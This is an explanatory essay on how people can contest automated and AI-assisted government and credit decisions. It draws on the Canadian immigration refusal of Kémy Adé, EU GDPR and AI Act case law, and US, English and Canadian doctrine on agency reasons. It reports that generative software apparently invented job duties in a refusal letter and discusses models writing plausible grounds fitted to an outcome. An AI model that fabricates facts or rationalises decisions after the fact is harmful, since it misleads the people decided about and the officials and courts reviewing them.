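# Contesting Automated Decisions When Software Writes the Reasons

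## Why agencies must give reasons and what changes when software writes them

Automated decision-making means using software to make or substantially shape a decision about a person, whether or not an official signs the result. Immigration departments, benefit offices, banks and insurers all use it. A body that refuses someone a visa or a benefit usually has to state its reasons, which the person can use to contest the decision before the same body, an appeal body or a court. Until recently, officials wrote these reasons themselves or picked them from standard wording. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them and can also summarize the evidence an official reads before deciding. Lawyers, computer scientists and agencies disagree about what makes such reasons open to challenge.

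A refusal in Canada brought the problem into the newspapers. In late February 2026 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, turned down Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence. Adé is a French health scientist with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing, and she was working at McMaster University as a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher. The department said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The duties listed in its letter included "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to have done. The Toronto Star broke the story in March, and Peoples Gazette gave a long second-hand account in *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline gets her nationality wrong.

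In a notice at the foot of the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI to support the processing of the application. It added that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had neither made nor recommended the decision, according to the passages of the Star's report in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The Star's reporter believed this was the first refusal to carry such a notice. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not reconcile the notice with the rest of the letter. "I would love to see what the officer saw," he said. He asked the department to reconsider and it reopened the file, as the Canadian lawyer Powell (2026) also reports in *Immigration Corner*. The published accounts don't give the outcome or explain how the robot panels got into the letter. Vukelic thinks the software hallucinated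 them, meaning that it produced a false statement as fluently as a true one. The notice makes that plausible, but an officer could also have pasted in text from another applicant's file.

The case is hard to reconcile with what the department had told Parliament. In September 2024, officials wrote in briefing lines for the minister, IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024), that the department did not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". An answer to Parliament that November, which openparliament.ca (2024) reproduces, was narrower. It stated that the department used no "external" generative tools for this purpose and had already drafted internal guidance on generative AI in application processing. The department updated its briefing lines on 12 February 2026, about two weeks before Adé's refusal. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) keeps the ban,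 and its next point lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use. Officials also announced a new internal chatbot for writing, editing, summarising and analysis.

The two statements are consistent only if summarising a file does not count as supporting a decision about it, and the department does classify the tasks that way. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, lists creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk administrative tasks outside the decision-making process, and promises to validate AI-generated information rigorously against reliable sources. After the Star's report, the department still told New Canadian Media, for its article *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. IRCC's public list of its tools, *Uses of technology across the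 department*, includes no generative tool. The classification is hard to defend in a case like Adé's. If an officer relies on a summary of someone's employment history to make a decision, an error in that summary can lead even a conscientious officer to refuse the applicant wrongly.

### What reasons are for

The duty to give reasons predates this software and serves several purposes. It makes the decision-maker think. An officer who has to write down why an applicant's job duties fall short must first look them up, and will sometimes find that they do not fall short. Written reasons also let the affected person know what to answer and give a reviewing body something to test. The legal article *Reasoned A(I)dministration* puts these last two purposes at the centre of the duty in EU law, since reasons help individuals challenge decisions and courts review them. Canada's Supreme Court asks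 for much the same in *Vavilov*.

The Adé letter served these ends better than one might expect. It failed to make the decision-maker careful, since whoever checked the text did not pause over the control circuits. But Adé could see within seconds what was wrong and which document would disprove it. A court could also have tested the letter by comparing it with the file; Powell notes that the Federal Court can set aside a refusal that rests on facts the file does not contain. If the officer had written only that Adé's duties did not match, Adé would have had to guess where the mismatch lay.

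An applicant who asks for reasons may want an explanation of how the decision came about, a justification of why it is right under the rules that govern it, or both. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that research on explainable AI has supplied mostly explanations, such as which inputs weighed most in a model's output, while people who want to contest a decision need justifications as well. Their position paper offers no new experiment. They use "justification" more broadly than an appeal lawyer would, to mean the norms and values behind the whole system, and they distinguish it from text that software generates afterwards to rationalise a single output. For an individual refusal, the narrower, legal sense matters most.

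Adé's letter contained a justification. The programme requires a certain kind of work experience, her duties were of another kind, and so her application fails. Anyone who accepts the claim about her duties has to accept the refusal. But the letter lacked an explanation of where that claim came from, including which software the officer used, what documents went into it, what came out and what the officer compared the output with. The notice about generative AI is only a small part of such an explanation. The difference matters because Adé could refute the false justification with a letter from her employer, but she could not tell from her own papers whether an officer had really verified the text.

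For that she would need the decision record, which is the evidence, inputs, outputs, drafts and notes that the agency kept about her case. Here it would include her application and reference letters, any prompt and generated summary, the drafts of the letter and the officer's notes. Vukelic was in effect asking for the record when he wanted to see what the officer saw. Since 26 May 2026, three months too late for Adé, the department has sent the deciding officer's notes with most refusals of permanent residence, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). It may remove parts of a note it considers private or sensitive. It advises applicants who go to the Federal Court to state that they have *not* received the reasons, even if they have the note, because the court can then request the complete reasons. So there are at least three accounts of a refusal, the letter, the note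 and the complete reasons, and the department does not state on that page whether generated text remains in any of them.

Traceable reasons are reasons that a reader can follow back to the evidence used, the rule applied and the official or body answerable for the decision. The rule behind Adé's letter is clear enough, but what it says about robot panels can't be traced to her evidence, since she had submitted nothing about them. The notice, as the Star reported it, identifies the person responsible for checking the text only as "an officer". IRB's *Practice notice* (2026), in force since 7 September, requires more of people who appear before a different body, the Immigration and Refugee Board, which hears refugee claims. Anyone who uses AI to write part of a document for the Board must declare it and name the person who verified the content.

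### Four arrangements that fail differently

The term "AI decisions" conflates several ways of dividing the work between officials and software, and errors enter at a different point in each.

Software may decide the case outright while a template supplies the reasons. Canada permits this only for approvals. IRCC lists a rule-based system that grants some electronic travel authorisations from start to finish, and the department says that no tool can refuse anyone. A lender that declines applicants by score is not limited to approvals. A wrong data field or a badly written rule will then affect every applicant it applies to, and each will receive the same standard wording, which names a category ("insufficient income") without the figure behind it. Still, the arrangement has some merit where the rules are simple, because the designers can attach to each rule a sentence stating it, and the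 applicant at least learns the ground on which the software acted.

In another arrangement, software recommends a decision and an official signs it. The department denies doing this for refusals, and it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a Toronto immigration lawyer, doubts that the training is enough. She told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to look for grounds to refuse a file once a tool has flagged it as high-risk. Among thousands of cases, she said, she has seen the language of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times. This is a practitioner's impression, and the notes could also omit the flags because they seldom matter. If she is right, the stated reasons may all be true and still leave out what tipped the decision.

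An official may also reach the decision alone and have a language model draft the reasons. Given the outcome and the file, the model writes grounds that fit the outcome, which may not be the grounds the official had. Ziaie Moayyed told the Star, in comments repeated by Peoples Gazette, that the same prompt could produce a refusal letter or an acceptance. The draft may contain invented facts. Even an accurate draft may do harm, because an official who no longer writes the reasons loses a chance to notice that a ground is weak.

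A language model can also summarise the evidence for an official to read, as the UK Home Office has tried with asylum interviews. Canadian immigration officers have used a simpler tool, Chinook, since 2018. It pulls an applicant's data out of the main case system and reduces pages of documents to a few lines. Immigration lawyers mostly learned of it from a government affidavit in July 2021, as Mach (2026) recounts in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. Chinook also helps officers prepare their reasons, as Karas and Asadi (2026) note in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. Canada's immigration department says Chinook contains no AI and recommends nothing. Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, replied in Mach's article that presenting information in a way that leads to a certain outcome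 amounts to a recommendation. The immigration lawyer Bellissimo (2026) likewise counts case summaries and refusal templates among the things that shape what an officer sees.

An extraction tool can omit a fact, but a language model can also invent one, so the risk is greater. An officer who relies on the model's summary may then reason carefully and honestly from a false premise. A colleague who checks the finished letter against the summary will miss the error because the two agree.

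Nobody can tell from Adé's letter alone whether the error came from a model that drafted the letter or one that summarised her file, but the difference affects what she was owed. If a model only drafted the letter, the officer may have had a true and sufficient ground that the letter left out, and the department could in principle refuse her again with the right reasons. If a model summarised her file, the refusal itself rests on the error.

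### The falling cost of a specific reason

The department finalised 2,690,350 applications and cases from January to August 2026, or about 11,000 a day, according to ImmigCanada's *IRCC Processing Update 2026* (2026). Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures that suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. At that pace, officers do not write individual reasons, and lawyers complained of boilerplate well before the department mentioned generative AI in a refusal. Cassandra Fultz, another practitioner who spoke to New Canadian Media, routinely sees refusals stating that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay" without addressing the evidence.

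Boilerplate is a poor reason, but it used to be weak evidence that nobody had read the file. Specific reasons were weak evidence that someone had, because they took time to write. An officer had to open an applicant's bank statement to write that it showed one large deposit in March. Language models can write specific reasons quickly without an officer reading the file, so most of this evidence is lost.

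Suppose, for illustration, that officers read half of all files closely, and give specific reasons in 40 per cent of the refusals they read closely and 10 per cent of the others. If a refusal gives specific reasons, there is an 80 per cent chance that an officer read the file closely (0.20 out of 0.25). If a model writes the letters and includes specific detail in 95 per cent of them whether or not anyone read the file, that chance drops to 50 per cent, the same as for any file. The letters look better, but the applicant, the appeal body and the officer's supervisor can infer less from them about whether an officer read the file closely.

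Officials can also write false or careless reasons without software. In November 2026 the Federal Court sent back a decision in which a member of the refugee tribunal had quoted a ruling that does not exist. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the man's lawyer blames carelessness and doubts that AI was involved, and that the tribunal tells its members not to use AI in writing decisions. People can invent specific reasons too, but they do it more slowly, and a department that wanted a tailored paragraph in every refusal would have had to pay staff to write them.

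Specific reasons, even when software produces them with little effort, also have an advantage over boilerplate because they give the person something definite to deny, as Adé found. But the error in her case was glaring. If a summary drops one of six duties or moves a start date by a year, the resulting letter reads just as well, and an applicant without a lawyer might accept it. Agencies can now produce reasons at almost no cost, but the work and expense of testing whether a decision and its stated reasons are correct have not obviously fallen for anyone. Much of the disagreement over generated reasons is about who bears that burden.

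Some hold that an affected person can contest a decision as long as she can understand the explanation. Others want reasons that can be traced to a record and to a decision-maker who must answer for them. A stricter group holds that a person must do the reasoning, even when software is available to write it up. Still others would accept generated reasons if the agency tests the whole system, including its drafts and human checks, across many decisions.

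## The case for a right to an understandable explanation

Someone who doesn't understand the grounds of a decision can't deny them or produce evidence against them, so a right of appeal is of little use to that person. People who put an understandable explanation first believe all the other protections depend on the right to one.

Suppose a lender answered a refused applicant by sending her the code of its scoring model, the data behind it and a log of every calculation. The lender would have hidden nothing, and a specialist might find a mistake given a few weeks. The applicant would be no better off than with a refusal without reasons. It would help her more to read that the lender counted a debt of €2,000 as unpaid and would otherwise have approved the loan. She knows whether she repaid the debt, and if she did, she probably has a bank statement to prove it.

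Cost also favours this view. Bulk decisions often concern sums too small to justify hiring a lawyer, let alone an expert, and most people who receive a refusal will never see a decision record or go to court. The explanation may be the only safeguard they use. It also makes it somewhat harder for the lender to change its reasons later. If the applicant proves that she repaid the debt and the lender then finds a different ground, it will have to explain why it didn't mention that ground the first time.

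On this view, it matters little who or what wrote the explanation. A generated paragraph that names the doubtful bank deposit would satisfy the right, but an officer's stock sentence about "a temporary stay" would not. Language models could even improve explanations, since they can put a technical ground into plain words or the applicant's first language at almost no cost.

The argument shows that people need an explanation they can understand, but it is much weaker support for the claim that such an explanation is enough, because a clear explanation can be untrue. Adé caught the falsehood in her letter because it concerned her own working life. Someone whose credit score is too low does not know how it was calculated. EU law has made an understandable explanation a legal right, and the leading case concerns this lack of knowledge.

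### How the GDPR's provisions fit together

The right to an explanation rests on three passages of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has no article by that name. The Court of Justice of the EU explained how the passages connect in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on credit scoring.

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Article 22(2) allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where a law authorises it, or where she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller (the body that determines why and how to use the personal data) to at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and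 contest the decision. A public agency would more often rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71 includes one in an otherwise similar list of safeguards. Recitals are part of a law's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles. They create no rights by themselves, so lawyers could argue for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) is binding. It entitles a person to ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about her and, if so, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Read alone, that could mean a general description of the system that is the same for every customer.

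The Court connected the passages through the purpose of the information, which it held is mainly to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). In a legal version of the argument from understanding, it held that those rights would not fully protect someone who had to contest a decision before she could understand the reasons for it. Citing Recital 71 in support, it concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her.

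All of this depends on the word "solely". If a bank employee refuses a loan after seeing a credit score, the bank can argue that a person decided, and the agency that calculated the score can argue that it made no decision. A loan applicant in Germany faced this problem. The credit agency SCHUFA disclosed the applicant's score and an outline of its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

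The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score came about. Metikoš (2025), whose column *A Procedural Sedative* is otherwise critical of the Court, credits it with closing an obvious loophole. The ruling leaves open how much reliance counts as strong. It also concerned a number, the probability that someone will repay, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to a generated summary of a person's file, although an official may rely on the summary just as strongly.

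### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then named Bisnode. CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

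The little it had told her was hard to believe. It gave her a score and said it had calculated the score by giving certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to this information, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had failed to give CK the information she was entitled to, or had at least failed to justify withholding it. The ruling became final, but the company gave her no more information. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what information the company owed her and appointed an expert.

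The expert listed what she would need as a minimum:

- the personal data that the company had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age bracket

To let her check all this, the expert added a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

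To illustrate the list with invented numbers, suppose the formula averages three factors, each worth up to 100 points, and CK received 90 for her age, 80 for her address and 85 for a third factor. Her score is 85. The intervals let her check whether her age falls in the bracket worth 90. If the operator turns away only customers who score below 50, her score cannot explain the refusal, so either the company used another formula or the operator received another score. Other people's scores and the data behind them would let an expert test whether the company had been using the formula or had produced it just to show her.

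The Vienna court thought that without a check of this kind the right of access would be useless, since any controller could provide incorrect information. In 2022 it referred the case to the Court of Justice, asking, among other things, whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can verify that it is accurate.

The Court of Justice of the EU answered in February 2025 that a controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the controller used them. The complexity of the system doesn't relieve the controller of this duty. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail doesn't meet it, because neither is concise and intelligible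 enough. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can show her what would have got her the contract, but not whether the refusal was right.

The Court also said that if the company had withheld the profile the operator relied on, CK could demand it under her right of access to her own data. If that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the profile that counted against her, and a plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough.

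Under the Court's ruling, a controller that considers some of the information protected, because it contains trade secrets or other people's data, must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law precludes an Austrian provision that normally ruled out access wherever it would endanger a business secret, because a state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

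The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what CK would receive. It didn't go through the expert's list item by item. The ruling came more than five years after she had won her case about a ten-euro contract.

### Whether the explanation has to be true

Metikoš, who researches explanation rights at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the judgment leaves people with "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". Companies select and write the explanations, and they have an interest in avoiding blame. Metikoš argues that if an explanation leaves out the technical material, outsiders have no way to check the company's simple account. The account may then calm the customer without helping her, which is why the column's title uses the word "sedative". Metikoš cites research on procedural justice that found people can value transparency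 and a chance to take part even when neither affects the outcome. If this is right, customers' satisfaction with their explanations is poor evidence that they can contest the decisions.

As a statement of the law, the objection goes too far. The words "actually applied" appear in the Court's formal answer to the Vienna court as well as in its reasoning, and the Court relied on them when it dealt with CK's mismatch. A company that invents an account of how it produced a score has not complied with Article 15(1)(h), however clear the account is. The Court held that a formula alone is not enough, but it did not forbid companies to disclose one, so a company could attach a formula to a plain explanation. However, the judgment does not clearly entitle CK to insist on the formula.

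Metikoš has a stronger argument about proof. The Vienna court had asked directly whether the recipient must be able to tell that the information is accurate. The Court of Justice merged this with two other questions and answered by describing what the company has to explain, which leaves open how CK would know that the explanation was true. It noted that another part of Article 15(1) lets her check that her personal data are correct, but a company can still misdescribe the rule it applies to correct data.

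CK had reason to be suspicious only because a refusal is inconsistent with very good credit. If the company had written that her address had lowered her score, that explanation would have fitted the refusal, and she would have had no particular reason to doubt it, even if it was false.

Review by an authority or a court partly fills this gap, because someone outside the company sees the material. But the trade-secret procedure starts only when the controller claims that some of the information is protected, so a company that sends a plausible but false explanation and claims no secrets never triggers it. The Vienna court also asked whether the reviewing body should itself check that the controller's information is accurate. In its answer, the Court gave that body the task of weighing interests and did not mention verification, though a judge who had the real formula would presumably notice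 if the explanation described a different one.

A customer can also complain to the data protection authority, as CK did, and the authority can demand all the information it needs from the company. Penalties connected with automated decisions can be large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links a fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22. The customer still needs some reason to complain, and the authority needs time to investigate. Metikoš expects overloaded authorities to give companies an easy way to delay. CK's five years lend this some support, although the Court of Justice paused her case for more than a year to await the SCHUFA ruling and its aftermath.

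The objection also has a technical side. For some models, different methods of explanation contradict one another, and Metikoš cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that their results would be better called "approximations" than explanations. Metikoš wants high-stakes decisions to be made with simpler models whose workings people can read directly, and complains that neither the GDPR nor the Court really addresses the problem. The judgment may help more than Metikoš suggests. If complexity is no excuse, and a company can offer only a rough approximation of what its model did, it has arguably not explained the procedure it actually applied. A claimant could argue that the company must switch to a model it can explain, though the Court did not go that far.

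Many generated reasons would fall short under the same wording. If a language model has merely fitted grounds to an outcome, the letter would fail the Court's test for a decision under Article 22, provided that someone discovered how the grounds were produced.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

These rights could soon matter to more people, because the EU is revising the article they depend on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which controllers may make them. It also specified that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

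The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first seemed to reject these changes. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. In April, however, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) presented a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its wording as a right but restores the point about contracts in a recital. The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also states in a recital that a controller may fully automate a decision even though a human could also take it. The draft keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

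Someone like CK could have argued that full automation was not necessary for a phone contract, since an employee could have looked at her application. The May draft would make that argument much harder. More companies could then lawfully automate refusals, and their customers would depend more on the explanation and the right to contest.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the May draft remains the clearest guide to what the governments want from that article. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according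 to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), from the German news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can only begin after that. For now, Article 22 applies in its original wording.

### A wider right under the AI Act

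Metikoš places some hope in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted when the column appeared. Its great advantage is that it omits the word "solely". It covers decisions that a deployer (the body using an AI system) bases on the system's output, so an official's signature does not remove the right to an explanation. The system must be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, and visa and asylum applications. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

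She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a law like this had applied to Adé, the first part would have helped her, because it concerns where a statement in the letter came from. The second part is closer to the grounds an appeal would challenge. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it mainly adds to the GDPR where a person took part in the decision.

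Article 86's wording does not settle Metikoš's objection, because "clear and meaningful" explanations could have the same problem as explanations under the GDPR. Metikoš hopes courts will read Article 86 as requiring interpretable models and as much access as possible for critical outsiders, but concedes that this would take a radically different interpretation. A court could more easily adopt the "actually applied" test from *Dun & Bradstreet*.

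It is unclear when the right begins. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), its resolution of 16 June on the amending law, moves the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission had drafted this delay for the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, which suggests that its date did not change. But a deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies. A person who receives a refusal today can try to invoke Article 86, but can rely on it with some confidence only from December 2027. The Act's duties to keep logs, which might show what the system did in that person's case, are also delayed.

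Even then, the tools that agencies use to summarise files and draft letters may not be covered. Article 6 of the Act exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. An agency could describe a drafting tool as polishing an official's finished decision and a summarising tool as preparation, much as Canada's immigration department classes summaries as administrative work. If that description is accepted, Article 86 gives the applicant no right to learn what role the tool played, even if an error in the summary led to the refusal.

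## The case for reasons that can be traced to a record and a decision-maker

CK, the Austrian phone customer, won a right to an explanation but no sure way to find out whether it was true. Advocates of traceable reasons start from this problem. They argue that a reason constrains an agency only if the agency acted on it and committed to it at the time, and someone outside the agency can check it against a record, because otherwise the agency can always supply a better reason later.

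Suppose a benefits office refuses a man support because his savings exceed the limit. He proves that the money belongs to his mother. The office answers that he lives with a partner who earns a salary. He proves that she moved out a year ago, and the office then finds that he filed a form late. He understood every explanation and refuted the first two, but he is no closer to getting support because the office was never held to the reasons it gave.

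Officials could always switch to a new ground, but a language model can find and write one up in seconds. That makes it even more important to require the agency to choose its grounds and keep to them.

A record lets the man check the decision. If the file contains his bank statement and a note that the caseworker counted the whole balance as his, he can show where she went wrong. He also needs someone who must answer for the mistake. A generated summary may misread the statement, the caseworker may rely on the summary, and a team leader may approve the letter without opening the file. The caseworker and team leader can then blame each other or the software. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that an agency can be held to account only if outsiders can understand its decision and can also identify who is responsible for it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI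 Legitimacy*, asks whether the public will accept being ruled by algorithms, and warns that such rule becomes "governance by no one" without justifications, identifiable authors and real reconsideration.

### The American rule against better reasons later

Courts worked out much of this argument long before the software existed. The American version goes back to the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering how to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000. Those shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but it made the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest because it thought that court decisions on the duties of trustees forbade such purchases. The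 Supreme Court concluded that those decisions did not forbid them.

The Commission's lawyers then offered a better ground for a strict rule, which was the agency's long experience of how much power managers have over a reorganisation. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the Commission might have had the authority to impose such a rule, but refused to uphold the order because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided. Judges must assess an order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". If they upheld it on another ground, they would be making a judgment that Congress had entrusted to the agency and that the agency had not made.

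Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought this would achieve little, since the Commission could "use more words". As he predicted, the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result in its second ruling, *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. So *Chenery* doesn't stop an agency from reaching the same outcome on better grounds, but the agency has to decide again and commit itself to the new grounds, which somebody can then challenge.

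*Chenery* determines which reasons count, and *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) requires those reasons to rationally connect the facts an agency found to the choice it made. The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It then concluded that the belts would not protect people effectively and scrapped the whole requirement. The Supreme Court held that doubts about the belts were a reason to stop accepting them, but not a reason to give up on airbags. The same test applies to small decisions. If an officer finds that one of a student's two sponsors has no money, she has a reason to disregard that sponsor, but she still has to consider the other one.

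The U.S. Supreme Court applied the two rules together in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that gave some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children protection from deportation and permission to work. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme on the sole ground that it was unlawful. A district court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to issue a new decision with fuller reasons. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, instead left the old decision in place and defended it in a memorandum that added new grounds, including a wish to send a message that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone.

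The Court refused to consider the additions. An agency whose explanation fails may explain more fully what it thought at the time, or it may make a new decision and give new reasons, but it may not attach new reasons to the old decision. The Court said this rule makes agencies accountable, keeps review orderly and gives the public some confidence that the reasons are not just "convenient litigating positions". The Court found the mistake from *State Farm* in Duke's original explanation. The legal objection she relied on concerned work permits and other benefits, and she had given no reason for also ending the protection from deportation.

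Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule exists to stop lawyers from inventing grounds in court, and that it shouldn't apply to a memorandum from Nielsen, the responsible cabinet member. He had a point about authority, since Nielsen could have ended the programme herself. But someone who has prepared a case against one ground is just as badly off when a minister replaces it as when a lawyer does. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) also defends the Court's refusal to consider the memorandum, though Eidelson co-wrote a brief for some of the challengers.

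*Chenery*, *State Farm* and *Regents* mostly assume that an agency meant what it wrote at the time, but the Supreme Court did not assume this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. He gave and signed this reason at the time, and the Court agreed that the evidence before him could support the choice. But internal documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one that would request it. By five votes to four, the Court found that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. The case is the closest precedent for a challenge to a generated reason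 because the Court rejected Ross's reason even though its timing and logic were sound.

### The English and Canadian versions

English courts reach a similar result by restricting the evidence an agency may bring. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the council had refused to house a family because it considered them intentionally homeless. When the father challenged the refusal, an officer swore a statement whose reasons differed fundamentally from those in the council's letter. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on them. An authority may use later evidence to clarify its reasons, and occasionally to correct a slip, but normally not to replace them. The court explained that people use the reasons to work out whether a challenge is worth bringing, and it worried that a lenient rule would encourage careless letters. The rule still leaves an agency some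 room to change its reasons, especially if the original letter was vague enough to be clarified in several ways.

Canada's leading case is *Vavilov* (2019), in which the Supreme Court told judges to begin with the reasons the decision-maker gave. Judges ask whether the decision shows "justification, transparency and intelligibility", and whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the facts and the law. If the reasons have a fundamental gap, a judge should not ordinarily fill it. The challenger must show that a flaw is serious enough to matter. Visa officers, who handle huge numbers of files, may keep their reasons short, but they must answer an applicant's main points.

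### Chinook before the Federal Court

Several rulings on Chinook show how far these principles apply when software helps prepare a refusal. Chinook runs in Excel. One module sorts an applicant's details into columns, and another offers officers ready-made refusal reasons that they can adapt. In *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), IRCC complained that courts had wrongly linked the tool to AI, but Chinook and language models raise the same question about whose reasons an officer's notes contain.

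An officer refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur who wanted to start a business installing lifts in British Columbia. Haghshenas argued that a decision made with AI could not be fair or reasonable until the government explained how the software had replaced human judgment. In the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input but held that this was irrelevant, because the evidence was that an officer had made the decision, and judges review the decision and the record. To look at the software instead would "elevate process over substance". The officer's notes were specific enough to withstand review. In them, the officer observed that the business plan forecast profits of over $540,000 in its first year but named no prospective clients.

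Afzal Raja, who had run a Pakistani restaurant in Iran for 30 years and planned another in a small Ontario town, argued more concretely that Chinook could pull data for many applications at once and generate notes in a fraction of the usual time. As a result, he claimed, officers did not assess each case properly. The Federal Court dismissed his case in *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) because he had no evidence that this had happened to him. The officer had written in the notes that Raja was not listed as a director of his own company, although the company's papers listed him. Justice Shirzad Ahmed treated this error as minor because the refusal did not depend on it. The officer could easily have missed the name by rushing or by looking at columns in a spreadsheet, but nothing before the court showed which had happened.

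Two students did better in June 2023 by challenging the reasons. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to take an MBA, and his employer had promised him a higher position afterwards. The officer doubted the plan because the employer's letter did not mention a raise, his earlier studies were in another field and he had held the same job for seven years. Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court noted in *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) that much of the text was boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. He did not object to boilerplate itself, but a court has to be satisfied that the officer thought about the facts of the case. He held that these reasons were "devoid of logic", since engineers with work experience often take MBAs.

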